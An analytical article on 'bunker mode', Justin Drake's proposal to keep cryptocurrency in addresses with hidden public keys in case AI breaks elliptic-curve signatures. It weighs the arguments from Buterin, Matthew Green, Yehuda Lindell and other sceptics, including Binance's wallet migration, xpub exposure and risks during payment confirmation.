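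The following day Binance published ten destination addresses. This was safe because an address of this type reveals only a hash. Rivas (2026) calculated in *Binance Moves $15.8 Billion in Bitcoin. How Real Is the Quantum Threat?* that by 7 December eight of them held about 340,526 BTC, worth $15.8 billion, or 1.7% of all bitcoin in circulation. One transaction moved 38,000 BTC, worth nearly $1.8 billion, for a fee of 2,350 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin), or about a dollar. According to EconoTimes' *Galaxy Research Says Binance Moved 340,525.76 Bitcoin (BTC) to SegWit Addresses* (2026), Galaxy Research found that at least one of the wallets involved had an exposed public key.

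The balances at the eight addresses ranged from about 23,000 to 66,000 BTC. A long-used Binance address had earlier held nearly 248,600 BTC. Spreading the money out leaves the holder less to sweep after a payment, because a payment from one address exposes only that address's public key.

The second half will be harder to follow. The first time Binance pays out from the 66,000 BTC address, it will have to move everything left there to another new address. An exchange that serves withdrawals all day cannot do this for each customer, so it needs a smaller working wallet whose public keys are exposed, and has to refill it in occasional large transfers. Checking a new address is also awkward, because a test withdrawal to confirm that money can leave would reveal the public key. The small test deposits Rivas found show only that money can arrive.

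Binance plans to update its proof of reserves, the evidence it gives customers that it still has their coins. Exchanges often prove that they control an address by signing a message with its private key. Publishing these signatures for the new addresses would expose their public keys and undo the benefit of the move.

### Why old coins might go first

Drake expects the first thefts to hit coins whose public keys have been visible for years, above all those of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. In the October post he thanked Satoshi's wallets in advance for shielding smaller investors, by Wise's account. Many of the earliest coins are in the pay-to-public-key format, so an attacker can read their keys directly. Nobody has moved Satoshi's in more than fifteen years, and whoever held the keys may be dead or may have lost them. As active owners migrate, coins like these will make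 up more and more of what is left exposed. (The analytics firm Glassnode counts about 6.26 million BTC with visible keys, old and new, as Stone notes.)

"Satoshi's wallet", however, is spread across many keys. Researchers usually credit Satoshi with about 22,000 early blocks, each of which paid 50 BTC to its own key. Each reward was worth about $2.8 million at the price of 3 December, well below Drake's $10 million threshold. At a week per key, a single cluster would need more than 400 years to collect them all. The old Binance address once held about 5,000 times as much as one of these rewards. Even if several keys were needed to spend from it, a thief who only wanted money would have gone there first. Drake's urgency about Binance fits these figures better than his remark about Satoshi, unless the exchanges have already moved their funds before an attack.

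A thief might also pick Satoshi's coins to profit from a panic. Stone recounts a scheme that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya described on a podcast in October, in which the thief drains Satoshi's wallet, bets on a fall in the price of bitcoin, then tells everybody. Stealing one 50 BTC coin might be enough, because the profit would come from the bet. A thief who wanted to keep the method secret would leave these coins alone, since they are probably the most closely watched on the ledger.

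Only the first kind of thief would give other holders an early warning. Holders would therefore be unwise to leave funds in exposed addresses in the belief that Satoshi's coins will move first.

### Bitcoin's advice from 2008

The dramatic name amused several Bitcoin supporters. Torpey reports that Juan Galt, a pseudonymous reporter for *Bitcoin Magazine*, joked that only an Ethereum developer would call avoiding address reuse "bunker mode". Adam Back, the cryptographer who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, pointed out that he had used the term in 2019 when discussing how Bitcoin will pay for its security in the long run.

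Satoshi gave this advice in October 2008, before the Bitcoin network started, recommending a new key pair for each transaction "to keep them from being linked to a common owner". The concern was privacy, because anyone who sees two payments to one address can tell that the same person received both. Using new keys also protects against a broken signature scheme, but only if the address hides the public key. Satoshi's own coins, for example, are spread over thousands of keys, much as the advice recommends, but every one of those keys in the pay-to-public-key format is public.

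Galt's joke is fair when applied to careful individuals on Bitcoin, whose software already does most of what Drake asks, but it is less fair to the rest of the proposal. Binance was still keeping a fortune at a long-used address 18 years after the advice appeared, and Ethereum users have never habitually changed accounts. Drake also wants holders to move every coin left at an address they have used, which ordinary wallets do not always do.

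### Getting out again

Bunker mode lets holders wait for a new signature scheme. To leave it, a holder must sign once more with the old scheme to send the funds to an address protected by the new one. If an attack takes a week, that last transfer is as safe as any other payment in bunker mode. But every signature that Bitcoin's rules accept depends on elliptic curves, so for now the funds can only go to another address of the old kind. This is why Drake says a safe exit requires "post-AI cryptography".

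Ethereum holders may be able to leave bunker mode sooner. Smart contracts, which are programs on Ethereum's ledger, can hold funds and require a different kind of signature before releasing them. Basis Desk reported on 3 December that Drake expects wallets and contracts to have production-ready tools for hash-based signatures within months. The network's own upgrade is targeted for mid-2028. If Ethereum meets that target and custodians finish moving by late February 2027, those that wait for the upgrade will have to keep changing addresses for about sixteen months. Bitcoin holders cannot yet estimate their wait because their network has not adopted a replacement signature scheme.

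## Vitalik Buterin's qualified support

Buterin replied to Drake on X the same day, 7 October. Chae Dong-su (채, 2026) reported in *비트코인·이더리움 서명, 양자컴퓨터보다 AI가 먼저 뚫을 수도…드레이크 ‘벙커 모드’ 촉구*, an article for the Korean news site Wikitree, that Buterin said people should take the risk AI-accelerated mathematics poses to cryptography seriously, but that he would not advise anyone to scramble to move their wallets now. Buterin thought it good practice to keep funds at an address that had never sent a transaction, for those who could do so easily.

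Buterin also made two points that were not in Drake's warning. He said he had lost more money to botched migrations than to hacks. He also doubted that lattices, which most people in the field consider a safe successor to elliptic curves, would get through the next two years of AI mathematics without being weakened.

### Losing money by moving it

CryptoSlate took Buterin to mean that the ordinary mistakes that lose people their cryptocurrency when they move it are a more immediate danger than code-breaking. A holder might copy the wrong address, perhaps because a scammer has sent a tiny payment from a look-alike address to get it into the wallet's history. Someone else might move everything to a new wallet and find a year later that the backup is missing a word. Others type their recovery words into a website that offers to do the migration for them.

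Drake's proposal avoids some of them. He stressed that the fresh address can come from the same seed phrase, the list of words from which a wallet computes all its private keys. A holder who keeps the same phrase has no new backup to lose. Holders could still send coins to a wrong address or fall for a fake migration site, and more will fall for such sites as more people believe they have to migrate.

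Like Binance, anyone who sets up a new wallet needs a way to test it without exposing the key. One way is to erase the wallet before funding it, restore it from the backup and check that the same address appears. This requires no signature, but few people do it.

Bunker mode also makes every payment a small migration. If a holder made a mistake that lost the balance once in a thousand migrations (an invented figure), the chance of losing it at some point over fifty payments would be almost 5%. The true error rate should be far lower on Bitcoin, where the wallet handles most of the steps, than on Ethereum.

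Buterin's remark reflects only his own experience, and he has probably moved funds more often, and through more experimental software, than most people. He also compares migration with hacks that have already happened. Nobody is known to have stolen coins by breaking the mathematics of an ordinary secp256k1 key, so past losses cannot show how large that danger is. His experience does support the narrower claim that if millions of people move their funds, some will lose money, whether or not an attack ever comes.

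### How far Buterin backed bunker mode

Reports that Buterin had backed bunker mode were about half right. He shared the worry behind it and liked the kind of address where Drake wants funds to end up. He did not dispute that such an address would help, whereas the investor Haseeb Qureshi doubts that bunker mode would protect holders. But Buterin did not join the call for the industry to organise a migration.

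| | Drake, October 2026 | Buterin, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Start planning now, because the worst case is months away | Take the risk seriously, but do not scramble |
| Who should act | The largest holders first, with several custodians named | Anyone who finds it easy |
| The move itself | A simple precaution, harmful if hurried | A proven way to lose money |
| What counts as safe | Public keys hidden behind a hash | The same for now, with doubts about lattices as the replacement |

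Drake and Buterin disagree less about speed than one might think from the headlines, since Drake also told people not to rush. In December, Drake exempted individuals with less than $10 million, so for most holders his advice is now hardly more demanding than Buterin's.

Drake and Buterin still differ over large custodians. Drake gave exchanges an answer, while Buterin's test of whether moving funds is easy mainly suits an individual with modest savings, who can wait without much worry. The test gives little guidance to an exchange with a fortune behind an exposed key, because the exchange has the most to lose by staying put and also the most work to do if it moves.

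### Why lattices might take "serious hits"

Drake's October argument contrasted elliptic curves with hash functions. Buterin was more concerned with lattice-based cryptography, whose security relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids of points. The US standards agency NIST standardized one such scheme, ML-DSA, for digital signatures in 2024. Buterin wrote that most people had assumed elliptic curves would break while hashes and lattices stayed safe. He saw a considerable chance that lattices would take "serious hits" to their concrete security within two years, and CryptoSlate reported that he meant ML-DSA among others.

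Concrete security is the number of steps an attack needs at the key sizes people use. A scheme that loses much of it can still be secure with longer keys.

Something like this happened in July to HAWK, the proposed lattice signature scheme in which Anthropic's model found a weakness. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained the result in the blog post *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026). The attack roughly halved HAWK's bits of security. Doubling the key size could in theory restore them, but HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, so larger keys would remove most of the reason to use it. Green also noted that the attack does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, because Falcon depends on a different problem.

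Nobody was yet using HAWK to secure money. If a scheme already in use lost half of its 128 bits of security in the same way, its users would have 64 left, close to the 60 at which Drake would call a key broken. Longer keys would help them only after they had all moved their funds again, with the losses that Buterin associates with moving. A network that switches to lattice-based signatures too early, or with too small a security margin, may therefore have to migrate its users twice.

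A wider security margin also makes signatures larger. ML-DSA comes in three strengths, with signatures of 2,420, 3,309 and 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for ECDSA. On a blockchain, thousands of computers have to download and check every signature.

The two years in Buterin's forecast end in October 2028, a few months after the mid-2028 target for Ethereum's upgrade, so a network on that schedule has to choose before it can know whether he was right. His doubt about lattices is a reason for Ethereum's plan to rely on hash functions alone. The forecast is hard to score because he gave no probability and "serious" could mean the loss of ten bits of security or sixty. The lattice attack that Anthropic published on 30 November would not count as serious by any definition, because at real key sizes it is slower than existing methods. However, Anthropic said in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces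 that the work had lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind ML-DSA.

### Buterin after the government's statement

On 2 December the US government announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It added that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*, for the news site The Record). According to Mowshowitz's timeline, Buterin criticised the communications that evening.

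Buterin's comments on the cryptography itself have been calmer than Drake's. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*, published on 7 December, reports that he thinks AI is unlikely to break existing algorithms completely. But he thinks some systems may offer too little protection at their current settings, and that developers may have to lengthen keys and accept slower performance.

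He was again thinking mainly of lattices. AI has made progress in multiplying integers and matrices, he said, and new methods of attacking lattices have appeared alongside that progress. An AI system can consider more variables and structures at once than a person can, so it may find constructions that no human researcher would have. But elaborate algorithms tend to have a lot of overhead, which can cancel out their theoretical savings in practice.

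This fits his October forecast, which was about concrete security. It is harder to say how far it contradicts Drake, because EconoTimes paraphrases Buterin and does not make clear whether "existing algorithms" includes elliptic curves. Even if it does, an algorithm can become unsafe to use without being completely broken. If secp256k1's security fell to 60 bits, a mathematician might say that the general method survives and only needs a larger curve, but a large cluster could crack any exposed key on Bitcoin. Bitcoin's users cannot switch to longer keys without a change to the network's rules.

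The calmer tone also did not extend to every part of Ethereum. EconoTimes had earlier reported that Buterin was concerned nation states might threaten the signatures of Ethereum's validators, the computers that vote on new blocks. Validators sign every few minutes with public keys that anyone can look up, so fresh addresses do not protect them.

Buterin expects any severe episode to be a single disruption, after which developers settle on tougher protections, rather than an endless series of failed defences. This assumes that cryptographers will still have computationally hard problems to build on.

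### Matthew Green's bleaker view

Green has questioned that assumption. In an October post on X, quoted by Cointelegraph, he raised the possibility of losing public-key cryptography as a whole. He is an academic with no stake in Drake's proposal, though he helped design the protocol behind the cryptocurrency Zcash.

His July essay explains why such a loss is conceivable. Ciphers like AES, in which both parties share one secret key, are deliberately messy. Public-key cryptography can't be as messy because it needs a calculation that is hard to reverse except for someone who holds a secret. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, including those behind RSA, elliptic curves and lattices. Green thinks too few researchers have worked on even the oldest of these for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists, and he is even less sure of the newer ones, including lattices.

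Drake makes the same argument about elliptic curves alone. The attack on HAWK lends it some support. According to Green, the model used only well-known tools but applied them more thoroughly than anyone before it, which suggests that human experts had left work undone.

In July Green drew a fairly optimistic conclusion from this. The world was already replacing its public-key cryptography, so AI could test the new schemes before everybody depended on them. He made an exception for the case in which AI undermines all the hard problems, or in which "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". Minicrypt is one of five possible worlds that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. In it, some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and public-key encryption does not exist. Two strangers could not agree on a secret over an open line, the way browsers and websites now do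 for every online purchase.

Cryptocurrency would fare better than the rest of the internet in that world, because digital signatures need only functions that are hard to reverse, and cryptographers can build such signatures from hashes. Losing public-key encryption would therefore affect holders of bitcoin or ether in much the same way as losing elliptic curves, and bunker mode would be the same stopgap.

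By mid-October, however, Green's pessimism extended to symmetric ciphers (those with one shared key, like AES). On 14 October, *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) linked to a series of Green's posts about AI's potential to far outperform people at breaking both symmetric and public-key ciphers. Symmetric ciphers and hash functions rely on much the same principle of thorough mixing. If AI could undo that mixing, the hash that protects a fresh address might also fail, and so might bunker mode.

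Schneier, a veteran writer on security, is more optimistic because he has more faith in cryptographers' habit of over-engineering. AES, for example, scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key size. The attack that Anthropic's model improved in July reaches only seven, and even then needs 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ messages that the victim has encrypted at the attacker's request. Elliptic curves have no spare rounds, and their margin comes from the size of the numbers, which may be of little use against a new kind of attack. Schneier's argument is therefore more reassuring about hashes than about the signatures Drake is worried about.

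Green has also made a bet that is relevant to Buterin's forecast. Hall, in *The 2040 Cryptography Wager*, describes it as a bet on whether quantum computers will break current encryption before mathematicians break its replacements. It concerns a method of setting up secure web connections that combines an elliptic curve with the lattice scheme ML-KEM. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda bet that quantum computers would come first, which leaves Green betting on the mathematicians. The loser donates to charity, and the bet runs to the end of 2040. Green evidently shares Buterin's doubts about lattices, but because the bet is about which event comes first, we can infer little from it about how soon he expects either.

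Green does not appear to have commented publicly on the government's December statement. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* on 4 December that the experts who could explain the discoveries were keeping quiet, and argued that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk.

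## The case that there is no evidence of a coming break

Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at Coinbase, a large American exchange, and a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University, sees no reason to expect AI to weaken elliptic curves, though Green and Buterin both think it could considerably weaken some cryptography. Torpey reported that on 8 October Lindell called Drake's warning "a really bad take" and wrote that there was "no evidence whatsoever" pointing to a break of decades-old hardness assumptions.

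Others in the industry agreed. Stone recounts that Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at Trezor, which makes devices for storing private keys, noted in October that no credible published research had undermined the mathematics of ECDSA. Coinbase said in a blog post on 28 November that there was no public evidence of a practical break in any major blockchain's signatures, according to Zhitong Finance's *AI“攻破”加密货币安全？* (2026). The research and brokerage firm K33 took the same view of Bitcoin that week.

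The sceptics have interests of their own. Coinbase held $377 billion of assets for customers at the end of September, and it stands to lose customers if they are frightened. But neither Lindell's job nor Drake's is a reason to dismiss what he says.

All these statements predate the US government's announcement of 2 December. The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had read new guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA) as a sign that two widely used 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Bitcoin uses neither curve, and the NSA has not confirmed the inference. Roberts (2026) wrote the same day in *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red* that there was no evidence that anyone had cracked the systems that secure Bitcoin. The sceptics' claim about the evidence may therefore soon be out of date, but their reasoning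 should be assessed separately.

### Theorems and hard problems

Lindell mainly argues that proving theorems with a model does not show that a problem assumed to be hard is easy. He wrote that there is "no logical basis whatsoever" for inferring a danger to elliptic curves from AI's "amazing math". Some of the alarm rested on misreadings. In October, Anthropic published work tracing the origin of the US government's standard curves. A podcast host took it as a sign of coming attacks, although Anthropic's post said the work revealed no weakness.

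Rob Hamilton, who runs the bitcoin custody and insurance firm AnchorWatch, objected by asking which part of the mathematics behind ECDSA was getting weaker. He did not think a break was impossible, but he wanted to see progress on something relevant. He also asked which open problems, apart from the discrete logarithm itself and the general question of P versus NP, would break ECDSA if solved.

Hash functions have often weakened in stages that outsiders could follow. Researchers described a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005 and carried out a practical one in 2017, which left twelve years to replace it. If elliptic curves were weakening the same way, one would expect papers describing attacks that reduce secp256k1's security to 120 bits, then 110. Nobody had published such a paper by October.

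Drake can reply that a lack of published attacks doesn't mean the first one is far off. His best example is the isogeny scheme SIKE. The US standards agency advanced it to a further round of evaluation in July 2022, and an attack that broke it appeared within about a month. Earlier papers had broken only altered versions. Hamilton's question is therefore a good test for gradual decline but a poor one for the sudden collapse Drake fears. Still, far fewer people had studied SIKE than have studied ordinary elliptic curves.

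Lindell also rejected Drake's claim that curves are less secure than hashes, pointing out that hash functions have historically been "more broken". More hash designs have indeed been broken, but none of the famous failures would let an attacker uncover a hidden key, which is all that matters for bunker mode. His point therefore weakens Drake's general claim more than it weakens Drake's use of that claim to support bunker mode.

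### Four decades of attempts

The sceptics' best evidence is the record of attempts to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. In 1997 the Canadian company Certicom offered cash prizes for solving a series of puzzles on curves of increasing size. The 109-bit puzzle took about 10,000 computers 549 days. The table shows that result and other milestones for general attacks, in which the private key could be anywhere in the full range.

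| Year | Size of the problem in bits | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 79 | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| 1998 | 97 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2002 | 109 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2009 | 112 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2016 | 117 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

Every team in the table ran Pollard's rho method on many machines, so the gains came from better hardware and programming. Between 1998 and 2016 the record rose by 20 bits, or about one bit a year. At that pace it would reach 256 bits around the middle of the next century.

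For the older discrete logarithm problem, a better method greatly increased the size of the largest case solved. In 2019 a team used a descendant of index calculus to solve a 795-bit case, which would have taken about 2³⁹⁷ steps with Pollard's method. No comparable jump had appeared for ordinary elliptic curves.

Mathematicians have tried to find such a break. In 1998 Joseph Silverman proposed an attack called xedni calculus ("index" spelled backwards), which moved the problem from a curve modulo p to curves over ordinary fractions, where much more theory is available. Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, took it seriously. He, Silverman and three colleagues then showed that the method would almost never succeed at practical sizes. They used the same theory that had made the attack look promising, which shows that mathematical structure can help explain why an attack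 fails as well as suggest one.

Successful attacks that exploit a curve's structure have worked on special curves, which either had a number of points that made them weak or used a number system that contains smaller ones. Designers can test for these weaknesses quickly. Sceptics conclude that claims that elliptic curves "have been broken" usually refer to curves that should not have been chosen.

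Real thefts have had other causes. In 2013 a faulty random-number generator on Android phones exposed the private keys of some Bitcoin wallets. Shortly before Coinbase's November post, Binance lost about $6.34 billion of cryptocurrency to attackers who used fake job offers, malicious software and stolen credentials to reach the service that signs its transactions. The attackers used a tool that involved AI, but as Zhitong Finance notes, the theft is not evidence that anyone broke the underlying mathematics. The Ethereum Foundation, Drake's employer, recently called AI a more urgent danger than quantum computers, chiefly because it can find flaws in code and improve existing attacks, according to InternetUA's *Ethereum готується до загрози від штучного інтелекту, а біткоїн поки в безпеці* (2026).

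Drake could counter this record with an episode from 2013, when a close relative of the elliptic-curve problem became much easier to solve within a few months. Mathematicians had studied this problem, discrete logarithms in number systems built from very small primes, for some thirty years. Antoine Joux and others found much faster methods, and the largest solved case went from 1,778 bits in February to 6,168 bits in May. These were classical attacks, found by people, on a problem that some cryptographers were relying on. Sceptics can fairly answer that the new methods improved on index calculus, which already worked in those systems, while there was no comparable method to improve for curves like secp256k1.

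### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, completed with help from the company's model Claude. EconoTimes' *Nadim Kobeissi Flags Access Gap in Advanced AI Research* (2026) describes the proof as machine-verified. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Since cryptography uses very large primes, many people wondered whether Bitcoin was at risk.

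According to EconoTimes' *K33* (2026), K33 said that progress on the hypothesis would not automatically give anyone a usable attack, because a result can matter a great deal to mathematicians without producing a method that an attacker can run. InternetUA sums up K33's advice as vigilance without panic.

K33 is right about the hypothesis, and its case can be made more strongly. An attacker never had to wait for the proof. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis, and computers had confirmed more than ten trillion cases. If a method could recover private keys provided the hypothesis was true, anyone could have run it years ago and checked the result against the public key. Proving the hypothesis guarantees that such a method works, but anyone who had used it to steal coins would already know that it did.

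Elliptic curves have their own Riemann hypothesis, which Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s. It limits the difference between the number of points on a curve and p + 1 to at most 2√p in either direction. This difference is t, the number that appears in the Frobenius map's rule. On the five-point curve modulo 7, t is 3 and the limit is about 5.3. For secp256k1, the limit puts the number of points at about 2²⁵⁶, give or take 2¹²⁹. Schoof's method of counting points relies on this limit.

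The version of the hypothesis that applies directly to these curves was proved half a century before anyone used them in cryptography. A designer can use it to work out how many keys are possible, but not to find the private key that belongs to a given public key.

The ideas in a proof might still help an attacker even if the theorem itself does not. The precedents are mixed. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s through a major result about elliptic curves over fractions, and three decades later nobody has turned it into an attack on the curves used in cryptography. But the attack that broke SIKE used an overlooked theorem that was already 25 years old.

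K33's argument also mostly fails to address Drake's. He cited AI's theorems as a sign of what the models can do, and did not claim that any of them could be used to break signatures. Even if one particular theorem is harmless, we still don't know what the system that proved it could find if somebody set it to work on secp256k1.

### P versus NP

K33 made a similar point about P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Private keys are easy to check, so a proof that the answer is yes (P equals NP) would mean they could in theory be found quickly too. K33 said such a proof might still not end cryptography, if the calculations took too long in practice.

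"Quickly" here has the theorist's sense, that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. Methods that take n⁷, n¹⁶ or n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps all qualify. For a 256-bit key, ignoring constant factors, a method that took n⁷ steps would need 2⁵⁶, few enough to count as a break on Drake's definition. One that took n¹⁶ would need 2¹²⁸, the same number as Pollard's method needs today. Krueger (2026), in an essay translated into Chinese as *马斯克警告AI破解密码学，比特币要归零了？*, gives the example of n¹⁰⁰⁰, which comes to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps.

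K33 added that a proof of the opposite, P ≠ NP, would not make Bitcoin safe. Krueger explains that such a proof would rule out quick methods for the hardest problems of this type, known as NP-complete, but the elliptic-curve problem is probably not one of them. A quick method for breaking ECDSA could therefore exist even if P ≠ NP.

This part of K33's argument supports the sceptics less than the rest. If even resolving P versus NP would not prove the curves secure, holders are relying almost entirely on the fact that past attempts to break them have failed, which was Drake's starting point.

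### How much reassurance the record gives

An eighteenth-century rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the risk based on that record. If someone starts with no idea how likely a break is in any given year, then after n years without one, the rule gives a chance of 1 in n + 2 for the next year. Elliptic-curve cryptography dates from 1985, so n is 41 and the chance is 1 in 43, or about 2.3%.

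That person has left out the possibility that no shortcut exists. Someone who gave that possibility even odds in 1985, and otherwise reasoned the same way, would now be about 98% sure that no shortcut exists and would put the chance of a break next year at about 0.05%.

Both calculations treat the coming year as one more year of the usual effort. AI may change that, so the table adds a case in which one year of AI research equals ten past years, though the figure of ten is invented.

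| Starting view in 1985 | Chance of a break in an ordinary year | Chance if AI does ten years' work in one |
|---|---|---|
| No idea how likely a break is | 2.3% | 19% |
| Even odds that no shortcut exists | 0.05% | 0.4% |

These numbers are not forecasts, but illustrate how two people can accept every fact in the record and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of several hundred. Drake argues for the right-hand column because he thinks AI makes the past a poor guide to the pace of discovery. The sceptics argue for the bottom row. Both could be right, in which case the chance would be about 0.4% a year. A break would then be far from imminent, but the risk would not be negligible because most of the money on two networks is at stake.

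Drake's other reply is that even a low probability of a break can justify modest preparation. Lindell unintentionally strengthened this argument. He pointed out that a general break of public-key cryptography would reach well beyond Bitcoin, because criminals could forge the certificates that identify a bank's website or pass off malicious software as a banking app. He meant this as a reason not to frighten people without evidence. But greater potential damage doesn't make a break any less likely, and it justifies preparing at a lower probability.

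The sceptics' best response is that alarm itself causes losses. After the official statements of 2 December, bitcoin fell by nearly 15%, from close to $60,000 to just below $51,000, with no sign that anyone had attacked it. Even so, a company can believe that nobody has broken the signatures and still hurry to replace them. On 3 December, five days after Coinbase's reassuring blog post, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, told staff that he had declared a "Code Red" to speed up work on post-quantum protections. According to Roberts, he did so because further discoveries might bring the danger closer.

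### What each side would have to show

Drake could support his warning without producing a stolen key. With Pollard's method, the number of steps doubles for every two bits added to the size of the problem. A general method whose step count grew more slowly would be serious evidence, even if it had only solved small curves. The series of miniature curves that Dallaire-Demers and colleagues published would suit such a test. Drake could also attach a probability to his forecast.

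Movements of old coins would be much weaker evidence. On 2 December somebody moved 200 BTC, worth more than $10 million, out of four wallets dormant for 17 years, and this added to the fear. Roberts notes that the coins went to a more modern wallet, which suggests a careful owner rather than a thief.

Nobody knows how to prove that the problem is hard, so the sceptics cannot be expected to do so. They could reduce the doubt by extending Shoup's theorem to some of the methods that use the coordinates of points. They could also ask a laboratory to set its strongest models to work on small curves for a stated time and report whether they found anything better than Pollard's method. A failure would replace the invented factor of ten with a measurement. The test would require the kind of research that OpenAI has told its staff to avoid.

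## The case that bunker mode would not protect holders even if Drake is right

Several people who work in cryptocurrency doubt that bunker mode would protect its users even if Drake is right and someone learns to recover private keys from public ones on ordinary computers. They argue that some keys are less hidden than their owners think, that holders cannot hide some parts of Ethereum, and that coins might lose their value after a wave of thefts.

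### Keys that someone else already has

Zach Herbert runs Foundation, a company that makes devices for storing bitcoin keys. He objects that outsiders can sometimes compute the public key of an unused address. A wallet can export an extended public key, or xpub, which is a string of 111 characters. If the owner shares it with an app or another third party, that party can derive the public keys of the account's addresses, both used and unused.

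An xpub contains a parent public key, K, and a value called the chain code. To compute public key number i, software hashes K, the chain code and i to get a number t, then adds tG to K. The owner's wallet gets the matching private key by adding t to the parent private key. Anyone with the xpub can compute the new public key without knowing either private key, just as anyone could add (2, 2) to (0, 6) on the five-point curve.

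This lets people watch an account or receive money into it without being able to spend from it. A web shop can give every customer a new address while the private keys stay in a safe. Portfolio trackers and tax software use xpubs to add up balances. The phone or desktop app that comes with a storage device normally holds an xpub, and some apps send it to the manufacturer's server to look up payments. People who share control of a wallet usually exchange xpubs when they set it up.

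Until now, sharing an xpub has mostly been a privacy risk. What Bitcoin Did's *Does Bitcoin Have Gatekeepers?*, an interview with the Bitcoin educator Andreas Antonopoulos, discusses xpubs alongside ways to improve privacy. If someone could break elliptic-curve cryptography, the danger would be much greater. The parent public key is a point on the curve, so an attacker who had the xpub would need to solve only one discrete logarithm to get every private key in the account. A careful holder might keep 100 BTC in fifty fresh addresses whose public keys are hidden from the public, but anyone with the xpub could take all of it by breaking one key.

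Drake's defenders can answer that an xpub is not on the blockchain, so a thief would have to obtain it as well as the method for breaking keys. That rules out most thieves and most victims. But the sort of company that may hold xpubs can lose customer data. In 2020 hackers published the names and home addresses of about 272,000 customers of Ledger, another maker of storage devices, though that leak contained no xpubs.

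Holders can also fix the problem by moving their money to a second account and never exporting its xpub. Most Bitcoin wallets can open a second account from the same seed phrase. Deriving each account involves hashing a private key, so an attacker can't use the first account's xpub to find the second account's keys. But the usual app reads the new xpub as soon as the account opens. To avoid this, holders have to run their own software to check balances, which few people do.

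Chain code withholding, which the technical newsletter and podcast Bitcoin Optech (2025) discussed in July 2025, is a partial remedy for shared wallets. A customer who shares control with a security company keeps the chain code and gives the company only the number t needed for each signature. The company can then help sign payments but cannot compute the keys of addresses it has not been asked about.

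Herbert's objection is serious for individuals, because using an address that has never signed is not enough to protect someone who has pasted an xpub into a tax program. Antonopoulos said in the interview that a system which only works if everybody has the highest level of technical skill is "not going to work". He was talking about Bitcoin in general, but bunker mode has the same weakness. The objection matters less for a big exchange, whose staff can find out which suppliers and auditors have its xpubs and set up new accounts without them. The problem is also less common on Ethereum, because most apps need only an address.

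### The minutes before a payment is final

Making a payment reveals the holder's public key before the network confirms the payment, even if the holder had kept that key hidden until then. An attacker who derived the private key from it in time could sign a rival transaction that sends the same coins elsewhere and offers a higher fee. Miners generally prefer higher fees, so they would probably confirm the attacker's transaction instead.

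Whether this matters depends on how fast the attack is. Bitcoin's blocks arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average, so the chance of waiting more than m minutes for the next one is e^(−m/10). The table assumes the payment goes into the first available block.

| Time needed to recover a key | Chance that a Bitcoin payment is still waiting | Ethereum blocks added in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 98% | None or one |
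| 9 minutes | 41% | 45 |
| 1 hour | 0.25% | 300 |
| 1 day | Practically none | 7,200 |
| 1 week | Practically none | 50,400 |

Drake's definition of a break answers the objection on its own terms, because an attack that takes a week leaves a holder in bunker mode with almost nothing to fear from an ordinary payment. (A payment with too low a fee is different. In busy periods such payments have waited for weeks, so the holder should pay enough to be confirmed promptly.)

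An attack that initially takes a week might get faster. Cutting that time to the average wait for a Bitcoin block would mean removing only another ten bits of security. If a discovery had already removed 68 bits, taking secp256k1 from 128 to 60, it would be odd to count on the next ten holding for long, especially if AI systems were working on improvements. An attacker could also speed up the attack by using more computers, if the method allowed them to share the work. Bunker mode therefore allows safe spending only while attacks are feasible but still slow, and nobody can say whether that period would last years or hours.

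Holders can shorten the exposure by sending transactions privately to miners who accept them, or through similar services on Ethereum, so that the public does not see the key until the payment is in a block. The payer has to trust whoever receives the transaction. On Bitcoin the payer may also wait longer, since a miner who finds one block in twenty takes more than three hours on average to find the next. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a single large transfer.

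A fast attack would not threaten coins that stay where they are. Their owners would be safe but unable to spend them. Wise describes bunker mode in roughly the same way, as deep cold storage with transactions only in an emergency. Someone saving for ten years could accept that, but an exchange that has to process customer withdrawals could not.

### The parts of Ethereum that nobody can hide

Eli Ben-Sasson, who runs StarkWare, objects that Ethereum relies on elliptic curves for more than holders' keys. The network also uses them for validators' votes, commitments to data and other infrastructure, none of which a holder can protect by changing address. StarkWare builds proof systems based on hash functions, so Ben-Sasson has a commercial interest in making this point, but he is plainly correct about the facts.

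Validators vote with BLS (Boneh-Lynn-Shacham) signatures. Software can merge thousands of these signatures so that they take up the space of one. Anyone who recovered a validator's private key could vote as that validator.

A KZG commitment, named after Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg, is a short value that represents a large batch of data and lets a computer check a piece of the batch without downloading the rest. It can be trusted only while nobody knows the secret number used to generate the network's public settings.

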